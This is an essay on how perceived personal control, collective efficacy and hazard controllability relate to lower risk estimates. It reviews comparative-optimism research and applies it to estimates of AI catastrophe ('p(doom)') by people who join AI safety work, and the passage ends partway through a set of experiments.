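# Perceived control, personal involvement and lower estimates of risk

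## What is being estimated, and what "control" means

People tend to rate a danger as less likely to strike them when they believe they can do something about it. Psychologists have studied this pattern for more than forty years, mostly with personal misfortunes such as car accidents, heart attacks and unwanted pregnancies. Some of them hold that taking part in an activity also lowers a person's estimate of its dangers. The question has recently come up about advanced artificial intelligence, which some researchers and campaigners think could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. People have changed careers or joined protests to prevent this. If a sense of control makes a car accident seem less likely, working to prevent an AI catastrophe might make it seem less likely too, whether or not the danger has shrunk.

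Suppose a software engineer reads about AI risk, starts losing sleep and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%. She joins a campaign to pause AI development, or a research group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A year later she sleeps well and puts it at 25%. Real people have made similar choices. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a report from a picnic for people worried about AI, describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Another guest, Elliot Callender, had spent more than a month protesting in front of OpenAI.

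Several things could have lowered the engineer's figure. She may have met new evidence, such as safety tests that went better than she had feared. The work may have given her a feeling of agency, a sense that she can affect the outcome, and this may have lowered the figure without any new fact. Her estimate may have fallen because her anxiety eased. Her new colleagues may say 20%, and she may have moved towards their figure, which is reasonable if they know more than she does and less so if she only wants to fit in. Or the risk may really have fallen, partly through the work of groups like hers. A real reduction can justify a lower figure only if she has some evidence of it, so this last cause overlaps with the first, though evidence can also show that the danger was smaller all along.

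Psychologists use the term "risk reappraisal" for lowering a risk estimate after taking an action meant to reduce the risk. The term applies whether or not the lower estimate is correct. For example, someone who thinks she is less likely to catch a disease after being vaccinated against it has correctly reappraised her risk. An illusion of control, by contrast, is a mistake by definition, because it means believing that one has more influence over an outcome than one does.

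People's own explanations only partly help to tell the causes apart. In the forum thread *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, someone about to join the British government's AI safety institute reported a lower estimate of risk and credited the "dramatic shift in the Overton window", meaning the range of policies that the public and politicians take seriously. The drop was moderate because advanced AI also seemed to be arriving sooner. The shift was a good, evidence-based reason to lower the estimate. But the writer was also joining the effort that made the future look better, so a feeling of agency could have helped lower the estimate without the writer noticing.

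If people inside the AI safety field gave lower or higher risk estimates than people outside it, the gap might be a selection effect, caused by who joins and leaves the field rather than by anyone changing their mind.

### Comparative and absolute estimates

The engineer's 40% is an absolute estimate, the probability a person gives to an event with no comparison to other people. Most of the psychology research uses comparative estimates. Comparative optimism means rating a bad event as less likely to happen to oneself than to the average similar person. *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, 2001) describes in detail the two ways researchers measure it.

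The direct method asks participants a single question, such as how likely they are to have a car accident compared with other people of their age and sex. They answer on a scale from −3 ("much less likely") through 0 ("the same") to +3 ("much more likely"). If five people answer −2, −1, −1, 0 and +1, the mean is −0.6, and the group shows comparative optimism. Some researchers reverse the sign. *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID-19* scored answers from −2 to +2, with positive numbers for optimism, and found means of 0.12 for needing hospital treatment after an infection and 0.33 for needing intensive care. Both means differ reliably from zero, but neither is large.

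The indirect method uses two questions and a subtraction. *Anyone but Me*, another study from the pandemic, asked participants how probable it was that they would catch the coronavirus, and how probable it was for a random person of their age and physical condition. Half of them answered about themselves first and half about the other person, so that the first number would not pull the second one the same way every time. A participant who says 20% for herself and 35% for the other person has a difference score of 15 points, and a positive score means comparative optimism. (Confusingly, that study calls the two-question version the "absolute" measure, because each question taken alone asks for an absolute estimate.)

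The second method gives more information. If the participant's score later grows from 15 points to 25, she may have lowered the estimate of her own risk from 20% to 10%, or raised the other person's from 35% to 45%. Researchers cannot tell which happened from an answer on the direct scale. As Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd point out, they cannot tell from the difference score either unless they also look at the two ratings separately. Only the fall from 20% to 10% is relevant to whether a feeling of control makes people think themselves safer.

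Neither method can show that a particular person is wrong. A non-smoker who thinks she is less likely than average to get lung cancer is comparatively optimistic, but she is right. Unrealistic optimism is optimism that the facts do not support, so detecting it requires an outside standard. Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues (2002), in *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism*, give the example of a student who expects an A and gets a C. They also distinguish both comparative and unrealistic optimism from dispositional optimism, a general expectation that things will turn out well, which in most studies has little or no correlation with comparative optimism.

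Researchers without an outside standard can still check a group's estimates for bias, since people cannot all be safer than their own average. Chambers and Windschitl (2004), in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, reason that unbiased answers should centre on "same as average", except when a risk falls very unevenly. If one person in ten carries nearly all the risk of some disease, the other nine are correct to call themselves less likely than average to get it. Nine correct answers of −1 and one correct answer of +3 give a mean of −0.6, the same as in the car accident example.

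These methods have almost nothing to measure when the risk is human extinction. If everyone dies, the respondent's risk is the same as the average person's, so the right answer on the direct scale and the right difference score are both 0, however likely extinction is. The absolute estimate can still rise or fall.

### Three beliefs that go by the name of control

In research on comparative optimism, "control" nearly always means perceived personal control, the belief that one's own actions affect whether an event happens. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd give the example of a woman who believes she has a great deal of control over whether she becomes infected with HIV, and therefore tends to see her own risk as low. Discussions of AI use the same word for two other beliefs. One is collective efficacy, the belief that a group, such as a movement or a research field, can affect whether the event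 happens. The other is hazard controllability, the belief that someone can control the hazard, for example that people can keep advanced AI under control. A person can hold any of these beliefs without the others.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours combines low personal control with high collective efficacy. He writes that each person has "a modest effect" on the outcome, while the general public together could have an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. PauseAI's *Take action*, a page for newcomers to a campaign to halt advanced AI development, addresses readers' belief in their own influence. It tells them that their actions "matter more than you think" and describes emails to politicians as "completely overpowered". A reader might accept that about her own emails and still doubt that the movement will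 win. Similarly, a researcher might trust her own technique but think others in her field are wasting their time.

Hazard controllability does not require personal participation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered into two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. An engineer who sees AI as a tool may do no safety work, belong to no movement and still give a very low estimate of risk, because she expects the developers to keep their systems under control rather than because she believes she has any influence herself.

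Callender's position is close to the reverse. He told Marketplace that once AI is superhuman "it'll break out once, and then it's game over", and he wants a complete stop to advanced development. This suggests he sees very little hazard controllability. But campaigning for a stop makes most sense if enough campaigners could bring one about, so his position fits with believing in at least some collective efficacy. Someone with both views should lower their risk estimate after news of a treaty, but hardly at all after news of a better way to contain a powerful model.

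Even hazard controllability can mean more than one thing. Wiblin argues that the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts have the know-how, and the machines come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations. This argument is about controlling whether such a system gets built, and it leaves open whether anyone could control the system once it existed.

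A survey question such as "Is the risk from AI controllable?" would mix these kinds of control. One person who answers yes might mean that their own work matters, and another that governments can intervene. There is no reason to expect joining a campaign to affect both beliefs equally. The psychological findings on control and optimism come almost entirely from studies of personal control.

### What a catastrophe estimate refers to

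A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People in the field usually call it p(doom), but definitions vary. Marketplace explains it as the probability that AI kills us all, while others include a future in which people survive but have lost all power over what happens to them. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, roughly 80% of 21 respondents from an online forum did not count such disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but it shows that even people who use the term every day disagree on what it covers. A commenter on the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* also complains that the figure could describe several different events, including AI takeover, human extinction, and extinction because of a takeover.

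One person's estimates show how much this matters. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the estimates of Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly ruins its future within those ten years. Two people asking Christiano for his p(doom) could therefore have received numbers that differed by more than a factor of two, with no change in what he believed.

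The dates and conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as the event. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post arguing that people should drop the term, points out that it can mean the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. It can also mean the probability that we die shortly after human-level AI or superintelligence arrives, assuming it does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2050, and a 50% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by then if it came. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, her probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. She can honestly say 50% or 30%, depending on whether she takes the question to assume that superintelligence arrives by 2050.

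An estimate of risk also depends on whether it assumes future safety work. The engineer in the opening example might think the risk would be 40% if all such work stopped today and 25% given the work she expects people to do. As a newcomer who knew little about the field, she may have given the first figure without noticing the assumption behind it. After a year of working in the field and seeing her colleagues' plans, she may give the second. Her estimate would then fall by 15 points even though she would have given the same two figures at the start if asked about each case separately. The only way to prevent this is to ask her in the same words both times, specifying the event, the date and the assumed amount of safety work.

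### Lower estimates and less fear

Even a real fall from 40% to 25% is not in itself a sign of bias. The earlier figure may have been the mistaken one, since a person who has just read a stack of alarming essays is not obviously a better judge than the same person a year later. We can eventually compare a student's expected grade with the actual grade, but we have no record of past AI catastrophes to compare her estimate with. We therefore have to judge the lower figure by her reasons for it and whether they support a change of that size.

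Feeling less afraid also doesn't have to mean thinking the event less likely, since fear is an emotion and a probability estimate is a judgment. Many people are terrified of flying even though they know their plane will almost certainly land safely. The engineer might likewise keep her estimate at 40% and sleep well because she is doing what she can. Behaviour is a poor guide to the estimate too. Callender told Marketplace about stepping onto a crosswalk with cars still coming to save ten seconds, a gamble he would refuse if he expected to have much more time left. He put the chance of being hit at one in 100 million. Someone watching might assume he thinks traffic is harmless, but by his own account he has estimated the danger and stopped minding it.

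Fear can raise people's estimates of their own risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe a 1987 study by Butler and Mathews in which students rated their risks a month before an important exam, a day before it and a week after. Both their anxiety and their risk estimates were highest on the day before. This is weak evidence that anxiety raised the estimates, because a student the day before an exam also knows better how badly prepared she is. In a 1998 experiment, Taylor and Shepperd told students that they were being tested for a medical condition, and most thought themselves less likely than the average student to have it. Some of those who believed the condition was serious then learned that their results would arrive in moments instead of weeks, and they raised their own estimates to the level of the average student's. The change in timing gave them no new information about whether they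 had the condition, and when the researchers adjusted statistically for anxiety, the effect of timing disappeared.

If dread can raise an estimate, relief can presumably lower one, and the engineer's calmer year might explain part of her 15-point drop. Her new estimate could be more or less accurate than the old one, depending on how much fear had inflated the old one. To test whether relief lowered her estimate, a researcher would have to ask her separately how afraid she is and how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, both before and after she joins.

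## Perceived control and optimism about personal risks

The link between control and optimism first appeared in comparisons between hazards. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 pleasant and unpleasant events differed from those of their classmates. On average, the students thought they were less likely than their classmates to experience the unpleasant ones. As Weinstein had predicted, they were most optimistic about events that people can control. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, Weinstein (1987) reported a correlation of .67 between rated controllability and average optimism across 24 unpleasant events.

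A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means that two measures show no tendency to rise and fall together. Here each event is one data point, with the students' average optimism about it on one axis and its average controllability rating on the other. (Weinstein prints the figure as −.67, because low numbers on the risk scale mean optimism.)

Later studies found weaker links between perceived control and optimism. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, Weinstein (1982) asked 100 Rutgers University students to compare their chances of 45 illnesses and causes of death with those of other students of their sex. Students also rated how controllable each problem was, from 1 (people can't do anything about the chances) to 5 (completely controllable). These ratings had a correlation of only .30 with optimism. One reason is that people also feel safe from some illnesses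 they cannot prevent. Epilepsy ranked fourth for optimism, ahead of alcoholism and lung cancer, apparently because students assumed they would already have it if they were ever going to get it. When Weinstein held that belief constant statistically, the correlation between perceived control and optimism rose to .45.

In the 1987 study, 296 adults in central New Jersey, rather than students, rated 32 hazards. The correlation between perceived preventability and optimism was .45, and optimism hardly varied with age, sex, education or occupation. But the hazards people considered preventable were often the same ones they thought they would already have experienced if they were ever going to. Once Weinstein controlled for that overlap, preventability no longer predicted optimism on its own. When he pooled all three studies, which together covered 69 different hazards, preventability again predicted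 optimism independently. The pooled correlation was .40.

Weinstein's main explanation was that people give themselves credit for their precautions and forget that others take precautions too. Someone who exercises and avoids fatty food may conclude that her risk of heart disease is below average, without considering how many of her peers do the same. This mistake should produce more optimism about controllable hazards, because people can take precautions against them. A second study in the 1980 paper tested part of this idea. Students listed the factors that affected their own chances of eight events, and a second group read the lists. The readers' optimism about those events fell but didn't disappear. Alternatively, people may be protecting their self-esteem, since admitting a high risk of something preventable means admitting that they look after themselves badly. Weinstein conceded in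 1987 that the findings on preventability fit both explanations.

### From hazards to people

These correlations show which hazards people tend to be optimistic about, but not whether a person who feels more in control of a given hazard is more optimistic about it than other people are. In the 1987 data, for example, the belief that a problem would have appeared by now had a correlation of .82 with optimism across hazards, but when Weinstein compared people who had rated the same hazard, the median correlation was only .13. Part of the gap arises because averaging over about a hundred people reduces the random variation in individual answers. Controllable and uncontrollable hazards also differ in other respects, such as how serious and how common they are, so Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd left comparisons between hazards out of their analysis of control.

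Researchers have therefore also compared people with one another, asking participants how much control they think they have over a hazard and how their risk compares with the average. By 1996 there was a sizeable literature on this kind of optimism, and Harris reviewed its relationship with controllability in *Sufficient Grounds for Optimism*. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite that review for a finding they describe as consistent, that people who perceive more control over an event show more comparative optimism about it.

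The main attempt to measure the relationship is Klein and Helweg-Larsen's (2002) meta-analysis, *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, which combined 27 samples with no participants in common. A meta-analysis converts the results of earlier studies to a common scale and averages them, usually giving larger samples more weight. People who perceived more control over a risk tended to be more optimistic about it, and the relationship was statistically significant.

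An often-quoted figure for its size, r = .49, comes from an earlier version of the analysis that covered 21 studies. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reported the figure in 2001 and called the effect large. The set of studies changed before publication, so the figure is not a substitute for the published result.

The earlier figure is still useful as an example. A correlation of .49 would mean a clear tendency with many exceptions. Differences in perceived control would account for about 24% of the variation in optimism between people, since .49 squared is .24. If a researcher split a large group at the midpoint on both measures and there were no correlation, half of the people who feel more in control than most would also be more optimistic than most. With a correlation of .49, and answers that follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds would be.

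A correlation also has no units. The same .49 could arise if people who feel in control put their risk at 10% and the rest put theirs at 20%, or if the figures were 19% and 20%, provided that estimates varied little enough within each group. So even a precise meta-analysis of correlations cannot show by how many percentage points a sense of control lowers an estimate.

Klein and Helweg-Larsen found that the strength of the relationship between perceived control and optimism varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they were at high or low risk, and how researchers measured optimism. The variation by measure suggests that part of the correlation depends on how the question is asked. The variation by nationality may reflect differences in what people mean by control. Klein and Helweg-Larsen discuss their results in terms of primary control (changing one's circumstances)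 and secondary control (adapting to them). With so much variation, an average would be a poor prediction for any particular group, especially one unlike the samples in the analysis.

Researchers also disagree about whether perceived control affects only how optimistic people are or also whether they are optimistic at all. Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009) concluded from the first of their four studies that perceived control determines whether people are comparatively optimistic or pessimistic, with pessimistic meaning that they think they are worse off than others. Harris, Griffin and Murray analysed seven samples totalling 1,436 people, using a statistical model that accounts for differences between events and between people at the same time. They found some comparative optimism in virtually all individuals and for virtually all events, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimism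 turns into pessimism whenever control is low.

A small British study shows why such patterns are hard to interpret. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* (Morgan, Reidy and Probst, 2019) compared 38 adults aged 18 to 25 with 40 aged 65 to 87. The younger group felt more control over accidents at home and were comparatively optimistic, while the older group were pessimistic. This seems to support Menon and colleagues, but the younger adults also worried less and had a greater taste for risk, and any of these differences could explain their optimism. The younger group had also had more accidents, so their sense of control did not come from a better record.

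### Whose estimate changes

Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd wanted to find out whether control lowers people's estimates of their own risk or raises their estimates of other people's risk, so they searched for studies of control that had asked about the two separately. They found six that compared people rather than hazards, but three did not report the necessary results. Two of the other three were about HIV infection and came from largely the same research team. The third, by Hoorens and Buunk, asked Dutch secondary school pupils about five misfortunes, including cancer, suicide and a drinking problem.

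The table gives the correlations that the review reports. A negative number means that people who perceived more control gave lower estimates of risk.

| Sample | Risk | Correlation with own risk | Correlation with the other person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 heterosexuals at low risk | HIV | −.14 | −.10 (not significant) |
| 147 gay men at high risk | HIV | −.28 | −.29 |
| 493 heterosexuals at high risk | HIV | −.24 | −.10 |
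| 84 Dutch pupils aged 15 to 18 | Five misfortunes | −.33 | .05 (not significant) |

In every sample, people who felt more in control thought their own risk was lower. The other HIV study, of 535 visitors to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, compared group averages instead. It too found a reliable difference only in people's estimates of their own risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd conclude that perceived control mainly affects these personal estimates.

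The correlations are modest, though. Squared, they correspond to about 2% to 11% of the variation in people's estimates of their own risk. The highest figure comes from the smallest sample, the pupils, who completed a different kind of measure. Their locus of control questionnaire measured whether a person generally thinks that her own actions or outside forces decide what happens to her, not how much control she thinks she has over cancer or AIDS in particular.

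The gay men are an exception to the review's conclusion. Among them, perceived control correlated almost equally with their estimates of their own risk and of the other person's risk. Perhaps men who thought they could protect themselves by changing their behaviour thought others could too. That belief would lower their estimates of everyone's risk and leave their comparative optimism roughly unchanged. This explanation is a guess, since there is only one such sample.

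Helweg-Larsen later found a similar effect on personal estimates about marriage. In a 2011 study with Harding and Klein, male students were more optimistic than female students about their own chances of having a happy marriage and of avoiding divorce. Differences in perceived control statistically accounted for part of the gap on both questions. But when the students compared their chances with other people's, control helped to explain the gap only for happy marriages.

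### People to whom it has already happened

In most studies, people who have been through a misfortune are less optimistic about it than people who have not. This fits the idea that a sense of control makes people feel safe, and that an accident or illness might take some of that feeling away. Experience could also have the opposite effect, if victims think the same misfortune is unlikely to happen to them again or resolve never to repeat their mistake.

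Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe a study by Burger and Palmer of students at a university near the epicentre of a California earthquake. Students questioned three days after the earthquake did not think themselves less likely than other people to be badly hurt in a natural disaster, although they were optimistic about most other misfortunes. A second group, questioned three months after the earthquake, did think themselves less likely to be hurt. The two groups gave similar estimates of other people's risk and differed only in estimates of their own. Similarly, in one of the HIV studies, people who had already had a sexually transmitted disease rated their own risk of AIDS higher, but not other people's.

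This resembles the pattern for control, and Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd discuss experience under that heading. They suggest that a bad experience weakens the belief, or the illusion, that one can prevent such events. They also suggest that a past misfortune is easy to picture happening again, and that victims may overestimate how common it is. They found no study that had tested which explanation was right. The earthquake is particularly weak evidence for the control explanation, since nobody thinks they can prevent earthquakes. The students were also probably still frightened three days afterward, and fear could have raised their estimates without changing how much control they felt.

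Experience without a mishap seems to have the opposite effect. In the driving study *Optimum bias and traffic accident risk perception*, people with more driving experience were more optimistic. They also put more weight on human factors as causes of accidents, and those who did so thought themselves better drivers. Years of driving safely may convince drivers that their own skill protects them. They may be partly right, since practice does improve driving.

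### Drivers, passengers and the shortage of experiments

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Someone who always uses condoms has more control over whether she catches HIV than someone who doesn't, and also a lower risk, so her answers about both may be accurate. A third factor may also affect both answers. Some researchers have argued that depressed people are less optimistic because they feel unable to get the outcomes they want, but low mood could also make all their answers gloomier. Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing people's sense of control and seeing whether their risk estimates change. In 2001 Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd wrote that no published study had done this for comparative optimism, and they called for such experiments as an important next step.

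A driver and a passenger in the same car face the same crash, but only the driver can steer. The psychologist Frank McKenna used this contrast in 1993 to study perceived control. People thought themselves less likely than average to have an accident when they were driving, but not when they were passengers. McKenna also compared accidents that leave the driver little control, such as a burst tyre, with those that leave a good deal, such as a skid on a sharp bend. People were more optimistic where the driver had more control. They were estimating risk, but for imagined situations that differed in more than control. A burst tyre is a different event from a skid, and people know how carefully they drive but may not know who is driving when they imagine being a passenger.

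Doğan had 307 drivers estimate their risk in both roles. The two estimates again differed, which Doğan treats as evidence of an illusion of control. Drivers who showed more of this illusion had been in more accidents, especially accidents in which they had played an active part. If the estimates differed simply because these drivers were better at driving, one would expect them to have had fewer accidents.

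Other driving studies have compared people or accidents rather than seats in the car. *Optimum bias and traffic accident risk perception* found that controllability strongly predicted how optimistic people were about particular kinds of accident. In *Self-bias in older drivers' judgments of accident likelihood* (1993), older drivers' general belief that they controlled events was the only significant independent predictor of how favourably they compared themselves with others of their age. Neither their age nor how much they currently drove made a significant difference. These results agree with McKenna's but are again correlational.

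Horswill and McKenna came closer to an experiment in 1999, when they showed people video footage of driving and asked some to imagine that they were driving and others that they were passengers. Those who imagined driving preferred to go faster. The study measured how much risk people were willing to take, but not how likely they thought a crash was. People might accept more speed as drivers because they think a crash is less likely, or because they enjoy driving fast and dislike being driven fast. Studies of choice have the same problem. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite work by Klein and Kunda showing that people prefer controllable risks to less dangerous uncontrollable ones. They explain this by saying that people think they are better than others at controlling danger. An estimate of risk may therefore lie behind the preference, but the preference alone would not show that it does.

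Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007) separated the effects on perceived risk of control and voluntariness, which usually go together. Someone who decides to drive, for example, has chosen the risk and can also influence it. In their experiments, control over the outcome made a risk seem smaller, but having chosen the risk made it seem larger, apparently because people anticipated how much they would regret the choice if things went wrong. Earlier studies that mixed the two may therefore have underestimated the effect of control.

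A different kind of experiment, which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd discuss outside their section on control, may be better evidence of how control lowers an estimate. Gerrard, Gibbons and Warner (1991) asked women in the US Marines to estimate their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. Before answering, some of the women reviewed their sexual history, listing each occasion and the contraception they had used. These women gave lower estimates of their own risk than the women who had not done the review, and similar estimates for others. Their estimates of their own risk were also lower than the pregnancy rate among comparable Marines implied. The researchers proposed that the women had concentrated on what they had done to avoid pregnancy. The review gave them no new control over the risk and no new information, so drawing their attention to their own precautions was apparently enough to lower their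 estimates, and in this case to make them too low.

### Estimates during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could compare a more controllable risk with a less controllable one from the same disease. People could reduce their chance of catching the virus by staying at home, but once infected they could do little about how ill they became. If perceived control increases optimism, people should have been more optimistic about avoiding infection than about avoiding severe illness.

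*Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found that participants were most optimistic about not infecting other people, less so about not catching the virus, and least about avoiding severe symptoms. The average score for infecting others was about 10 points higher than for catching the virus, which was about 5 points higher than for severe symptoms. The authors suggest that differences in control are one possible explanation. But people also tend to think especially well of themselves on moral matters, and infecting someone else is a moral failing in a way that having a weak immune system is not. That could explain why participants were most optimistic about not infecting others.

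In the British survey described earlier, *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID-19*, the 645 respondents were optimistic about not catching the virus in the next month, but about half thought themselves more likely than the average person of their age and sex to catch it in the next year. Control does not explain this difference well, because the precautions are the same over a month as over a year. Perhaps people felt in control during a lockdown but less so about what would follow it. The researchers could not check this because they had only assumed which outcomes people saw as controllable.

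Hoorens, Scambler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, surveyed 8,696 Dutch-speaking adults, nearly all in Belgium, during the first lockdown. Participants rated how far a person could control infection and its severity, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). The averages were 3.32 for infection and 1.48 for severity. Optimism was also higher for infection (0.58) than for severity (0.26), on a scale from −2 to +2. Unlike the British respondents, this group was optimistic about the coming year as well.

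People who saw infection as more controllable were more optimistic about avoiding it, but the correlation was only .21, less than half the .49 in the early meta-analysis. If the group were split at the midpoint on both measures, as in the earlier example, about 57% of the people who perceived more control than most would also be more optimistic than most, compared with 50% if there were no link. For severity, the correlation was .11. Both correlations are small, and the sample was large enough to measure them precisely. They may be small partly because participants were asked about control by people in general. A participant could agree that people can control whether they become infected and still doubt her own ability to avoid it.

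In the same study, belief in control over infection had practically no correlation (−.01) with optimism about severity. A general cheerfulness that raised every answer would have produced a positive correlation, so cheerfulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the link between perceived control and optimism. However, people who thought severity was controllable were also somewhat more optimistic about infection (a correlation of .16).

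Hoorens and colleagues then tested whether the difference in control explained why people were more optimistic about infection than about severity. When they took this difference into account, the gap in optimism became much smaller but did not disappear. They conclude that control explains at least part of the gap and note that the two risks also differ in other ways.

People who had probably had COVID-19 were less optimistic than others about avoiding infection (0.45 against 0.60), in line with the earlier research, but slightly more optimistic about severity (0.33 against 0.25). The researchers had expected this might happen, because anyone well enough to fill in a survey had probably had a fairly mild case. A bad experience that turns out better than feared can evidently make people more confident about its consequences, and these people had some reason for their confidence.

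## Whether the link between control and optimism is a bias

People who feel in control of a risk tend to rate themselves safer than others, but this is a bias only if they are wrong. Adam Harris and Hahn argued in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) that unbiased people can give the answers that psychologists usually interpret as unrealistic optimism. (A different Harris reviewed the research on controllability in 1996.) Adam Harris, de Molière and colleagues applied the argument to control in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) and ran five studies to look for a bias that the argument could not explain.

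The critics accept the principle behind the research, that if people judge their own risk correctly, the average of their judgments must equal the average risk. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, add that this holds even when only some people have a family history of a disease, provided that everyone correctly combines what they know about their family history with the disease's true frequency. The problems come from how researchers collect the judgments and from small errors unrelated to optimism.

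### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Scale attenuation happens when the answer scale is too short for the people at high risk, as in the earlier example of a disease that threatens mainly one person in ten. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knows for certain whether they will be among them. Those 6% circle +3, the highest answer available. The other 94% know that their risk is zero, a little below the average of 6%, so they circle −1. The mean is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1), or −0.76. A psychologist would report comparative optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to cancel out, the 6% would have to circle nearly +16, but the scale stops at +3.

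Some direct evidence supports this effect. Otten and van der Pligt found less optimism on a scale from −100 to +100 than on one from −4 to +4, although Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite another study from the same year as an exception.

Minority undersampling arises because researchers question a sample rather than the whole population. A random sample of 100 people should contain six who will get lung cancer, but it has about a 44% chance of containing fewer than six and only a 39% chance of containing more. With five, the group's mean falls to −0.8. This can happen even on a scale with no upper limit. Undersampling can therefore make most studies of a rare disease lean towards optimism, but the samples with too many future patients overshoot by more than the others fall short, so the errors should cancel out over a large number of studies.

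Base rate regression starts from a mistake that isn't optimistic. People tend to overestimate the base rate of a rare event, which is how common it is in the population, because guesses have more room to be too high than too low. Suppose that 6% of people get a disease but everyone believes the figure is 10%. Of the people who will get the disease, 80% have a family history of it, compared with 20% of those who won't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, someone who starts from 10% should put her own risk at 31% if she has a family history and 3% if she doesn't.

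If the base rate were 10%, 26% of people would have a family history, and their estimates of their own risk would average exactly 10%. Because the base rate is 6%, only 23.6% have one, and the estimates average 9.3%. People therefore look comparatively optimistic, because they rate their own risk slightly below the 10% they give the average person. But they are too pessimistic about themselves, since their true average risk is 6%. Asking for two separate percentages avoids scale attenuation but not this problem.

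All three effects grow stronger as events become rarer, and psychologists have mostly studied rare misfortunes. For rare good events, the same effects make people look pessimistic. Most people will never be famous, so most can accurately rate their chances of fame as below average. People who are optimistic about their own futures should instead rate their chances as above average, so researchers can use rare good events to test the two explanations against each other.

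### Why control should strengthen the pattern

If people knew nothing that set them apart from the average, everyone should answer 0. But people do have such knowledge about risks they can control, because some take precautions and others don't, and each person knows what she does herself.

Suppose that 20 people in 100 smoke, and that smokers have a 20% chance of lung cancer and non-smokers a 2.5% chance. The average risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 6%. The 80 non-smokers correctly judge their risk to be below average and circle −1. Even if all 20 smokers circle +3, the mean is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3, or −0.2. Now take a disease that also strikes 6% of people, but that nobody can prevent or predict. Everyone circles 0. A researcher who compared the two diseases would find more optimism about lung cancer, the controllable one, even though nobody had made a mistake about either.

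The same reasoning applies to differences between people. If a study includes non-smokers who correctly report high control and low risk, and smokers who correctly report low control and high risk, perceived control will correlate with optimism. Harris and colleagues therefore say that their account predicts the result of Klein and Helweg-Larsen's meta-analysis.

This is how people who judged their risk accurately would answer, but the participants in those studies may not have judged theirs accurately. The argument also depends on people using their control differently. If everyone took the same precautions, those precautions would give no one a reason to think she was safer than average.

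### Tests with life events and games of chance

In Study 1, Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to compare their chances of 40 life events with those of other women in their year, on a scale from −5 to +5. The list followed Weinstein's 1980 study, with some rarer good events added. On average, the students thought the bad events less likely to happen to them than to others (−0.32), as is usual, but they also thought the good events less likely (−0.46). They were pessimistic about starting on a salary above £40,000 (−1.38) and optimistic about owning a home (1.28), which they expected 72% of their classmates to do. In a small follow-up, 84 students were also pessimistic about common misfortunes.

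The students also rated how common, controllable and desirable each event was. Perceived frequency accounted for 58% of the variation between events and controllability for another 6%, while desirability explained nothing on its own. The effect of control depended on desirability, as one would expect if people use control to avoid bad events and bring about good ones. In the fitted model, though, more control went with lower ratings for bad events but made almost no difference for good ones. When the researchers entered all the predictors at once, the contribution of control fell just short of statistical significance in some versions of the analysis and just reached it in another.

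Study 1 found the familiar link between perceived control and optimism, but it can't establish the cause. The link would appear if people knew their own habits, but also if they overrated their ability to protect themselves. The evidence against wishful thinking is stronger, because wishful thinking should have made the good events look more likely.

The other four studies gave everyone the same information, whether they were judging their own chances or someone else's, so any difference between the two sets of estimates would be a bias. Study 2 asked 96 students to imagine a hospital where a deadly virus had contaminated some of the beds, shown as black squares in a grid. Half estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. The students' estimates for themselves were no lower than those for Sarah and, if anything, slightly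 higher.

In Study 3, 389 Americans judged two imaginary situations online. In one, a player would lose $100 if at least two sixes came up in four rolls of a die. In the other, a falling container might poison a city's water supply. Participants gave similar estimates whether the loss would be theirs or other people's. But they thought the same event more likely when its consequences were severe than when they were harmless.

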